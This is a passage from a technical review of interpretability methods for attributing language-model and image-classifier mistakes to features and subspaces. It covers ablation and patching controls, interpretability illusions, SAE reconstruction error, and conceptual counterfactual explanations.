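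Interventions support the separation. In the Markov experiment, suppressing the task plane in the middle layers erased 132% of the benefit the network gained from context on the main tasks, so it did worse than it would have without the context. The same intervention erased only 13% of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks. Suppressing a subspace chosen for its effect on minor tasks erased nearly all of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks and 2% on the main ones. However, this subspace was chosen only from directions orthogonal to the task plane, so the result can't show that the relevant directions are naturally orthogonal. Both interventions also subtracted 2.5 times the targeted component, a stronger disturbance than removing it.

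Yan and colleagues prove that a network can't represent a wide enough range of new tasks accurately while staying close to the task plane, but the proof doesn't require right angles. They tentatively suggest that the right angles arise because later layers use a hidden state's position in the plane to judge which familiar task is present. Information about unfamiliar tasks would distort this judgement if it lay in the plane, so on this account training pushes it out. They add that orthogonal arrangements minimise interference when there is enough room. But a later layer could also avoid the distortion at other angles, by reading the plane's coordinates with an oblique projection. The explanation is therefore a stronger reason to expect the two kinds of information to be separable than to expect them to be orthogonal.

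### Class means and neural collapse

The task vectors are far from orthogonal. In a network trained only on the three main Markov chains, their pairwise cosines were −0.41, −0.44 and −0.64. Vectors that add to zero can't all be orthogonal. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described the regular arrangement that such vectors approach in classifiers.

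When image classifiers were trained further after their training error had reached zero, the last-layer hidden states of each class drew together around the class's mean. After subtracting the overall mean, the class means also approached equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the classifier's weight vectors lined up with them. Together, these changes are called *neural collapse*.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let the C centred class means be unit vectors with the same cosine c between every pair. Their sum is zero, so its squared length is zero too:

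C + C(C − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(C − 1)

The cosine is −0.5 for 3 classes, −0.11 for 10 and −0.001 for 1,000. Its magnitude equals the Welch bound for C directions in C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes.

Whether class means are orthogonal depends on where the origin lies, so a report on their orthogonality is incomplete without the origin. For example, three class means at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, but subtracting their average from each leaves vectors 120 degrees apart.

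As before, the last-layer gradient of the loss for a confident mistake is roughly the wrong class's weight vector minus the right one's. Under full collapse, its dot product with every other class direction is zero, because both weight vectors have the same cosine with that direction and the two terms cancel. The projections onto the right and wrong classes count part of the gradient twice, so their squared lengths add up to C/(C − 1) times the squared length of the gradient. The excess is 50% for 3 classes, 11% for 10 and 0.1% for 1,000.

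Neural collapse describes averages over the training data, at a stage when the network classifies all of it correctly. The hidden state of a misclassified test image may lie far from every class mean, so the geometry of those means is little help in explaining how that state went wrong.

Language models don't meet the usual conditions. *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024) states the result for classes with equal numbers of examples, but some words are far more common than others. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which treats next-token prediction as classification, lists two further requirements: very similar hidden states should belong to the same class, and training should continue past zero error. The same text can continue with different words, so a language model can't reach zero error on ordinary text.

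The vocabulary is also too large, because equal angles between 50,000 centred class means would take 49,999 dimensions and GPT-2 small has 768. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalised hypothesis in which the classes spread as far apart as possible over a hypersphere, without all the angles being equal. The near-random average that Liu and colleagues found for output rows doesn't show whether language models reach such a spread.

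### Large models and natural text

Yan and colleagues looked for similar geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were word exercises, such as translating a word into French or giving its antonym, and the unfamiliar ones were odd variants, such as writing a word twice. At its best-fitting layer, the subspace for familiar tasks accounted for 51 to 70% of the variance in hidden states from those tasks. In 11 of the models, it accounted for at most 12% of the variance in hidden states from unfamiliar tasks.

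The figures for ordinary prose were 5% or less in those 11 models. A low figure for unfamiliar tasks therefore mostly shows that their hidden states lie outside the subspace for familiar ones, as those of unrelated text do. It doesn't identify a separate subspace that the models use to solve them. In Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 41% for unfamiliar tasks and 38% for prose, so even this separation was missing. Yan and colleagues didn't intervene on the pretrained models and describe this evidence as observational.

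Large models may also have too little room to keep every feature's subspace orthogonal. Five planes need only 10 of the 120 dimensions in Shai and colleagues' main network. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions has room for 2,048 orthogonal planes, but a large model may represent many more features than that. Shai and colleagues argue that the case for factoring is even stronger in large models, because the joint representation grows exponentially with the number of factors. This is a good argument for giving each factor a small subspace, but it doesn't show that the subspaces stay orthogonal when there are too many for the available dimensions.

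Spare room isn't enough to prevent overlap either. The representations of shapes in Pertl and colleagues' graph networks overlapped despite it, because the networks detected the shapes from much of the same evidence. Shai and colleagues' main experiment removed that source of overlap by using factors that vary independently and have their own symbols. Features in natural text often occur together and depend on the same words, and the semantic axes that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured in Llama models overlapped strongly. The related features behind a mistake like "Sydney" may therefore overlap more as triangles and squares did than as five independent processes would.

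## Testing whether the blamed subspace caused the error

An attribution implies a prediction about what would happen if the blamed part of the hidden state were different. Researchers can test it by changing that part and rerunning the rest of the network. They then check whether the change restores the right answer, how many correct answers it spoils, and whether a random change of the same size works equally well.

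### Ablations and controls

Let P be the orthogonal projector onto the blamed subspace, h the hidden state of the failed run, h′ that of a successful run, and m the average hidden state over many inputs. The usual interventions are:

| Intervention | New hidden state |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h − Ph |
| Mean ablation | h − P(h − m) |
| Subspace patching | h + P(h′ − h) |

The choice between mean ablation and zero ablation matters when hidden states always have a large component in the subspace. If the average component along a direction is 10 and the failed run's component is 11, mean ablation removes 1 unit. Zero ablation removes all 11, which may push the hidden state outside the range that later layers normally receive.

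Overlap between features can distort these tests, as it distorts attributions. Suppose the feature directions are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the second feature is active, at a strength of 1. Projecting out the first direction leaves (0, 0.8), so the reading along the second direction falls from 1 to 0.64. If the second feature had caused the mistake, this ablation might repair it and make the first feature look responsible. Fitting both features jointly and subtracting only the first feature's contribution, which is zero here, avoids the problem.

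A repair succeeds only if the model then gives the right answer. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney, and ablating the "largest city" feature changes its answer to Melbourne, the feature affects the output, but removing it doesn't correct the mistake. A repair is also weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a change that makes the model guess at random corrects about half of its errors.

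If intervening on a subspace doesn't fix the error, the subspace may still have caused it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that later components that are normally inactive can compensate for an ablation and hide its effect.

Ablating random subspaces shows how much any disturbance would change the answers. The random subspaces should have as many dimensions as the blamed subspace, and ablating them must also move the hidden state equally far. In a 2,304-dimensional hidden state, a random direction holds about 0.04% of the squared length on average. Ablating a direction that holds 30% moves the hidden state about 26 times as far, so researchers need to scale up the random change to match.

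Even changes of equal length may not be comparable, because hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. Engels and colleagues recount that replacing hidden states with SAE reconstructions seemed to harm a language model more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work, the gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen hidden states. Such differences have the same uneven spread as real data.

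The control must also account for how the researcher found the subspace. If they test 1,000 features and report the one that repairs the most errors, its effect may look large even if none of the features is relevant. A fair test would compare that feature with the best of 1,000 random directions, or measure its effect on errors that weren't used to select it.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and ablating the blamed subspace corrects 60 of those errors but spoils 80 of the 800 correct answers. The ablation removes 30% of the original mistakes, but accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The subspace probably contributes to both right and wrong answers. If the ablation spoiled only five correct answers, that would be stronger evidence that the subspace contains something specific to the mistakes.

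### Activating a dormant path

A subspace patch can also repair an answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear network. For an input x, its three neurons hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x. Suppose the input is 1 in the failed run and 5 in the successful run.

| What the patch copies from the successful run | Hidden state | Output |
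|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first two neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching along the direction halfway between them turns the difference in the first neuron into activity in the second, which raises the output to 5. The third neuron, which normally carries the information, stays the same. Copying the first two neurons in full has no effect, because the second is zero in both runs.

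The general construction combines two orthogonal unit vectors. A *disconnected* direction a differs between the runs but has no effect on later layers. A *dormant* direction b hardly differs between the runs but could change the output. If Δ is the difference between the two hidden states, patching along (a + b)/√2 adds

½ (Δ · a)(a + b)

The part along *a* has no effect, so the change in the output comes entirely from the part along *b*. Since *a* and *b* are orthogonal, using orthogonal directions does not prevent this false result. Ablation can also produce it. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the failed hidden state leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0, the same output as removing the third neuron.

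Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2, using John-and-Mary sentences. The model uses the position of the repeated name to decide which name comes next. Earlier work had found that one feedforward layer contributes very little to this decision. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching changes the model's answer in the intended way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports from their results that patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

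In an earlier version of the experiment, about half of the direction's squared length lay in the layer's *null space*, the set of directions that its output weights map to zero. Patching along only the other half had less than a third of the full direction's effect. The researchers also ran the search on a feedforward layer with random weights and found a direction with an even larger effect. This is a useful control for the search because random weights can't store anything the model has learned.

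Such directions may be common. In models like GPT-2, each feedforward layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the null space of its output weights makes up at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space. Features from earlier layers often leave traces in this null space. The output weights can also write to nearly any direction in the residual stream, including directions that later layers use but this layer doesn't normally write to.

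The same mechanism may explain why earlier work found that a small edit to one layer's weights can change a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work through a dormant path. If editing layer 10 changes the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", this alone doesn't show that layer 10 produced the mistake.

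Makelov and colleagues also describe a more convincing case, in which DAS found a direction in the residual stream for the position of the repeated name. Patching along this direction reversed about 80% of the model's predictions. The direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with a separately computed difference of means, and the patch worked mainly through the attention heads that earlier research had identified as copying the name. The researchers think subspace patching is less prone to this problem in the residual stream than inside feedforward layers.

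### Objections to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions it refers to reflect how a network represents information, and that a good method should find them. Hidden states normally vary partly within the next layer's null space, so even a faithful feature direction can lie partly in it.

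The three-neuron network has been used to criticise one test for illusions. The test removes the null-space part of a direction and patches along the rest. If the effect is much weaker, the test classifies the direction as illusory. For the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remaining part raises it to only 1.8. The test therefore classifies as illusory a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

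But this result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is only about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives the full output of 5. In this example, rescaling makes the direction look less illusory, although Wu and colleagues expected it to look even more illusory. The rescaled patch also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because both remaining parts lie along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. A network with a single output is therefore too simple for the rescaled test to distinguish the two directions.

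Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. They measure how often a patch produces exactly the answer that a hypothesis predicts. Patching the directions in feedforward layers did so in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In a study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, DAS reached about 85%. A patch that reduces the preference for the right name by 46.7% can have a real effect and still leave the model's answer unchanged most of the time.

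Makelov and colleagues discuss another interpretation, in which the layer contains two subspaces that both represent the feature but normally cancel each other out. They find this implausible as a general explanation because nearly every feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream would need such a pair.

Tracing an error means finding what caused it in the failed run. In the three-neuron example, the dormant neuron was inactive then, so it can't have produced the mistake, even if activating it reliably restores the right answer. This holds whether or not one calls the direction an illusion.

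Comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component can reveal a dormant path, but the comparison isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Checking that the patch is small doesn't help either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the whole difference between the runs. In the three-neuron network, the whole difference is (4, 0, 4), with length 5.7, and the misleading patch adds only (2, 2, 0), with length 2.8.

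However, no input can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1), since the second neuron is always zero in normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such an unnatural state as harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later computation, as when it lies in the next layer's null space. The state is harmful to an explanation if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that the test doesn't detect.

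### What observations leave open

Researchers often choose a feature because its activation correlates with an error, and then intervene on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such observations generally don't determine the effect of the intervention.

Correlations, differences of means and probe coefficients computed on observed inputs can't always determine how changing the hidden state would change the output. Suppose two networks compute the same hidden state, and its second coordinate is zero for every observed input. The first network outputs the first coordinate, and the second outputs the first coordinate plus ζ times the second, where ζ can be any positive or negative number. Both networks give the same output for every observed input, so all these measurements are the same for both. But adding one unit to the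 second coordinate changes the second network's output by ζ and leaves the first network's output unchanged.

Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the average change made by an intervention lies outside the span of the differences between observed hidden states. In that case, for any chosen attribution value, some network fits the observations and gives that value. The result holds for a wide class of networks, even with a limit on how sharply their gradients can vary. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences within a group spanned at most 10 dimensions. Almost all of a typical steering change lay outside that span.

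This also applies when a researcher compares a failed run with a successful one. Comparing their outputs gives the total effect of the difference between their hidden states. A feature's share of that effect depends on what would happen if only that feature changed, which neither run shows.

The proof doesn't limit researchers who have access to the network's weights. They can compute the gradient at the observed hidden state, which gives the first-order effect of any small change to that state in that network.

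Guo and colleagues then compared gradients with linear probes as ways of predicting the effects of interventions. They also split the difference between the two predictions into three parts:

- The effect of correlated features that the probe includes but the intervention doesn't change. In the earlier example of faces, a probe for smiling would also pick up the effect of open mouths.
- The difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the network's average slope at the individual prompts, which can arise when the output is a curved function of the hidden state.
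- The tendency of large changes to occur on prompts where the network is unusually sensitive or insensitive. This matters for ablations, because the amount they remove varies between prompts.

The experiments used four pairings of a language model and an SAE, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured the log-probability of an answer, so they concerned model outputs in general rather than mistakes. When ablating a single feature had a measurable effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in only 17 to 35%. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens, which may help explain why it did worse than chance. Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient.

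Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the first altered the hidden state four times as much. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates how large the gap between a feature's rank and its effect on the output can be.

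### Does less overlap limit spill-over?

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf tested whether making feature directions more orthogonal reduces unwanted side effects. They begin with a model in which the correct output depends on the true strengths of the features, while the network reads each strength by projecting the hidden state onto that feature's direction. They change one feature by an amount s and compare the probabilities that the network gives with the correct ones. Averaged over all features, the expected squared difference is at most

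½ a² (n − 1) q (Kσ² + s²)

Here n is the number of directions, q is their average squared cosine, K is the number of active features and σ² is the variance of their strengths. The number *a* is the largest factor by which the step from feature strengths to output scores can stretch a vector. The formula assumes that the active features are chosen at random and that their strengths are independent and average zero.

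The bound on side effects shrinks as the average overlap falls, but in a large dictionary the average overlap can't be much lower than it is for random directions. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1)q is 28.4 if the directions are random, and by the Welch bound it can't be below 27.4. The bound on side effects is also very loose at this size. If *a* and s both equal 1, it is above 13, although the squared distance between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2. The formula explains why overlap could cause side effects, but it is little help in estimating their size.

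The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B and an existing SAE with 65,536 directions, of which 20 were active at a time. Miller and colleagues trained four versions of the SAE further on maths problems, penalising the squared cosines between its directions with a strength of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. They then fixed the directions, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 so that all information had to pass through it, and trained the language model to work with it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, didn't differ significantly between the four versions.

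To test interventions, the researchers found 12 features for male first names and took 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys. They wrote each problem with each of the 12 names, then replaced the feature for that name with each of the 11 others, for 3,960 tests in total. With no penalty, the new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions. That share rose with each increase in the penalty, to 74.9% at the strongest setting, while accuracy on the maths stayed about the same. When they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem.

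Two further measures compared each solution with the one the model wrote without the intervention. *Shared text* is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both solutions in the same order, possibly with gaps, divided by the length of the original solution. *Feature divergence* measures how much the set of active SAE features changed. Less spill-over should mean more shared text and lower divergence.

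| Penalty | Shared text | Feature divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave the best results, but the two weaker ones did worse than no penalty. The improvement in shared text at the strongest setting was also small, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps with the interval for no penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty made names easier to replace than that it steadily reduced spill-over.

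Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the maths was also an easy test of side effects, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on the character's name. The effect of ablating a feature such as "largest city" would be harder to isolate, since correct answers to other questions depend on it. They also retrained the language model around the new directions, so their results apply to a modified model rather than the one that made the original mistakes.

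Of the four SAEs, the one trained without a penalty on overlap had the most overlap, so Miller and colleagues conclude that features don't become orthogonal on their own. But they compare the SAEs only with each other, and a penalty should reduce overlap whether it starts above, at or below chance. They measured overlap by summing the squared cosines between all pairs in samples of 1,024 active features. A suitable baseline would have been the sum for random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is about 227.

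### Feature directions and mixtures

If a network stores overlapping features and computes with them, it has to suppress small false readings without losing real ones. Researchers call this *feature-specific error correction*, where "error" means interference rather than a wrong answer. A network that does this should respond more strongly to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. In 2026, researchers tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

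They took hidden states from an early layer, usually on short pieces of web text, and rotated them towards a chosen direction without changing their length. Small rotations had almost no effect near the end of the network. The researchers recorded how large the rotation had to be before the later hidden state changed by more than a set threshold. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted the curve

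|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

The values *x* and *y* are the rotation's components along the two directions when it crosses the threshold, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone. If the exponent *p* is 2, the curve is a circle and neither direction is special. If *p* is greater than 2, the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture of the two directions needs a larger rotation than a single direction does. As *p* approaches infinity, the curve becomes a square, so each direction has its own independent threshold.

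The table shows the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive directions are differences of means for 14 concepts, such as gender and wealth, and for 10 natural and 9 programming languages.

| Directions | Average exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
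| Differences between random hidden states | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The researchers also tested contrastive directions in the other five models and varied the layers, thresholds and source texts. The average exponent was always between 2.24 and 2.63. In Gemma, it fell steadily towards 2 as they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones.

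An exponent of 2.42 departs modestly from a circle, which has an exponent of 2. At 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions would need a rotation about 6% larger than either direction alone. The increase would be 0.5% for an exponent of 2.03 and 41% for fully independent thresholds. The directions may be imperfect estimates of the network's real features, which would bring the measured exponent closer to 2.

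The test also left out 210 of the 528 contrastive pairs because their directions overlapped too much (a cosine of 0.1 or more). The method makes each pair orthogonal before measuring it, which would distort directions that are close together. Features with overlapping directions are the most likely to interfere with each other in an attribution, so the test provides the least evidence about the cases where a correction would be most useful.

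The researchers mention that networks may also resist small changes because training made them robust in general, or because later layers move unusual hidden states back towards normal ones. When they searched for directions with the highest exponents, some of the directions they found didn't otherwise behave like features. A high exponent can therefore support the choice of a feature direction, but it can't show that the direction represents a feature, or that the feature caused a particular mistake.

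### The unassigned part

If an SAE's features account for 0.7 of a total effect of 1.0, the remaining 0.3 comes from the change in reconstruction error. Rescaling the features' shares to sum to 100% would hide that contribution.

Besides predicting the reconstruction error itself, Engels and colleagues used linear probes to predict its squared length, and explained 70 to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Researchers can therefore often tell in advance where an attribution will be incomplete, but predicting the size of the missing part doesn't show which features it contains.

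They then divided the reconstruction error into a *linear* part, which a linear function of the hidden state can predict, and a *non-linear* remainder. The linear part probably includes features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and the remainder seems to contain fewer of them. SAEs trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, while those trained on the remainder left 59% and learned features that were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to ignore when tracing a mistake.

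Making the SAE larger may not remove the non-linear part of the reconstruction error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, this part stayed roughly the same size as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly affected the non-linear part. SAE outputs from the preceding attention layer, feedforward layer and residual stream each predicted only 6 to 10% of the whole reconstruction error.

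Another experiment examined how Gemma 2 2B uses the part of its activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. The model had to choose the next verb after openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the correct verb is plural. Researchers first found about 1,000 SAE features and reconstruction-error terms that seemed important for the task. They then replaced the error terms at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13, where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every component averaged.

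Restoring the values of about 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the missing information therefore seems to affect the answer through features that later SAEs capture. An attribution at layer 19 might assign this part of the network's error to named features, whereas one at layer 12 would leave it in the reconstruction error. The researchers couldn't tell whether the earlier error terms held unfinished versions of those features or other features that the SAEs hadn't captured.

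### Selection thresholds

The blame an SAE leaves unassigned can also change abruptly. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score and keeps only a fixed number of the highest scores. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, and only one of them can be active. If a small change in the hidden state lowers the first score to 0.48, the first feature's activation drops from 0.50 to 0 and the second's jumps from 0 to 0.49.

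Now suppose that strengthening the first feature by one unit raises the loss by 1, and strengthening the second by one unit lowers it by 1. The actual change in the hidden state lowers the loss by only 0.02, but the first feature's share is −0.50, the second's is −0.49, and the reconstruction error's is +0.97. These shares sum to the correct total of −0.02, although nearly all of the assigned blame comes from the SAE's selection rule.

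An *attribution graph* estimates how changing each feature at one layer would affect the features at the next. The usual version assumes that the same features stay active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this assumption fails in small Pythia language models. In five pairs of public TopK sparse autoencoders, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations.

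Li's *margin graph* predicts the new score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then selects the highest scores again. For one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 74% of the true change to 12%. The usual graph had a much smaller error, 7.5%, for SAEs with a ReLU, whose activations rise gradually from zero. The margin graph reduced that error to 2.2%.

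Better predictions of feature activations didn't lead to better predictions of the model's answers. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured the change in its preference between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual one, while predicting no change gave 0.237. The test kept the reconstruction error fixed at its original value, but in the real network that error also changes and cancels much of the jump caused by features entering and leaving the selection.

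Retraining the SAE from a different random start can also change the graph. Li expressed the features of one SAE as combinations of the features of another. The second SAE's graph could then reproduce 85% of the first graph's squared size, counting only the features active in the first. When Li also limited the second graph to its own active features, the share fell to 47%. Most of the difference came from features just below the selection threshold, so tracing the same mistake with two SAEs could lead to different features even if both SAEs contain the relevant directions.

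## Errors traced to features in trained models

Several studies trace trained models' mistakes to concepts, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or particular weights. They treat overlapping directions differently, and not all of them test their attributions by changing the model.

### Conceptual counterfactuals for image classifiers

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) explains an image classifier's mistake by finding concepts that would correct the label if added to the image or removed from it. If the classifier labels a zebra as a dog, for example, the explanation might be that the image needs more stripes. The method, *conceptual counterfactual explanations* (CCE), is an early example of tracing individual mistakes to directions in a hidden layer.

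They started with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each one they trained a concept activation vector, usually on 100 images that showed the concept and 100 that didn't. They kept the 168 concepts whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new images.

CCE adds a weighted sum of the concept directions to the hidden state *h* of the misclassified image, and looks for the weights *w* that minimise

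L(h + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the right class, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each *c* is a concept's unit vector multiplied by the largest amount of that concept in the example images. The first term favours a correct label, the second (α = 0.1) pushes most weights to zero, and the third (β = 0.01) penalises large weights.

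Limits on the weights keep the change plausible. The method can't add a concept the image already shows, remove one it lacks, or go beyond the range found in the example images. A positive weight means that adding the concept would help correct the label, and a negative weight means that removing it would.

CCE fits all the weights together, so the concept directions don't have to be orthogonal. Suppose correcting a mistake requires raising the right class's score by 1, and the gradient of that score is (0.6, 0.8). One unit of "snow", along (0.6, 0.8), raises the score by 1, and one unit of "mountain", along (1, 0), raises it by 0.6. Tested separately, both concepts seem to explain the mistake. In the joint search, correcting the label with "mountain" alone would take a weight of 1.67, so the penalties favour a weight of 1 for "snow" and 0 for "mountain".

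Abid and colleagues tested CCE on 20 classifiers with known flaws. They trained each classifier to recognise five animals and planted a misleading cue in its training set. In one set, every photo of a dog contained snow. For each classifier, they collected 50 misclassified photos of the animal without its cue and checked whether CCE ranked the missing cue among its top three concepts.

| Method | How often the planted concept was in the top three |
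|---|---|
| CCE, all concepts together | 95% |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| CCE on a classifier without the planted cue | 4% |
| Three random concepts | 2% |
| Gradient along each concept | 0.3% |

Most of the advantage of fitting the concepts jointly comes from one classifier, which had learned to associate dogs with chairs. The joint search found "chair" in 98% of that classifier's mistakes, while testing one concept at a time found it in 36%. Across the other 19 classifiers, both methods averaged about 94%. Testing concepts separately was better for seven classifiers and worse for six. Apart from the dog classifier, overlap between concepts therefore seems to have mattered little in most cases.

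The gradient score performs surprisingly poorly. Abid and colleagues note that it was designed for averages over many images, not for explaining one. It also measures the effect of an infinitesimal step along a unit vector, whereas the one-at-a-time version of CCE takes a full step, scaled to the concept's range. Curvature is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the researchers trained only the last layer and changed the hidden state just before it. The class scores are linear functions of that hidden state, and only the softmax adds curvature.

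CCE can find a planted cue without finding the cause of each mistake. One classifier saw elephants only with buildings during training. It correctly labeled 82% of a sample of elephant photos with buildings and 72% of a sample without them. If it would have mislabeled 18% of the second sample even with buildings present, roughly two thirds of its mistakes on that sample probably had another cause. Yet CCE ranked "building" among the top three concepts for all 50 mistakes. Adding a building might well have corrected those labels, even where the lack of one hadn't caused the mistake.

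The explanation also depends on which concepts are available. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept from the set, CCE usually ranked related ones highest. For the classifier trained on dogs with beds, the top concepts were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", which hint at the bed to a person who knows what to look for. For medical images, CCE sometimes returned concepts such as "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because their directions resembled those of relevant skin textures.

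The medical cases involved mistakes that nobody had planted. One classifier for 114 skin conditions had an overall accuracy of only 20%. Its training data contained 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. In 23 of the classifier's 24 mistakes on dark-skinned patients with this condition, "dark skin" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights.

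In the other case, a classifier had learned to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from front-view chest X-rays at one institution. The researchers chose 150 side-view X-rays from another hospital that the classifier had misclassified. "Lateral view" received the most negative weight in all 150 images.

Both results fit known gaps in the training data, and medical specialists found the explanations plausible. But the limits on the weights made these findings easier to obtain, because only concepts that CCE detects in an image can receive negative weights. Abid and colleagues also didn't retrain either classifier on more images of dark skin or side views to see whether the mistakes disappeared.

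### Comparing wanted and unwanted completions

CCE requires labelled examples of every concept. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead used the directions of an SAE in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They sampled several completions of the same prompt from one language model, then paired an unwanted completion with an acceptable one.

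For each completion, they estimated how its loss would change if the hidden state's component along an SAE direction *d* returned to its average value:

A = −(g · d)((h − m) · d)

As before, *h* is the hidden state at one token of the prompt, *m* is the average hidden state over many inputs, and *g* is the gradient of the loss at *h*, where the loss is now the negative log-probability of the completion. A positive A means that removing the feature's unusual activity should make the completion less likely. They averaged A over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the acceptable completion's average from the unwanted completion's average.

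Both completions follow the same prompt, so the hidden states over the prompt are identical. If g′ is the gradient for the acceptable completion, the difference at each token is

A − A′ = −((g − g′) · d)((h − m) · d)

The formula estimates which active features made the unwanted answer more likely relative to the acceptable one. It doesn't compare the model's internal state before a good answer with its state before a bad one, because those states were the same at the end of the prompt. Random sampling led to the different answers.

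The formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder and projects *h* − *m* onto each direction separately. In the earlier example with directions along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this would attribute an effect of size 0.6 to a feature that hadn't changed. The values for different features therefore can't be added up, and several near-duplicates could all rank highly for the same reason. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use dictionaries with 2 million directions, so much overlap is unavoidable. But they needed only a shortlist of features for further testing, and double counting does less harm there than it would if they were dividing the error among features.

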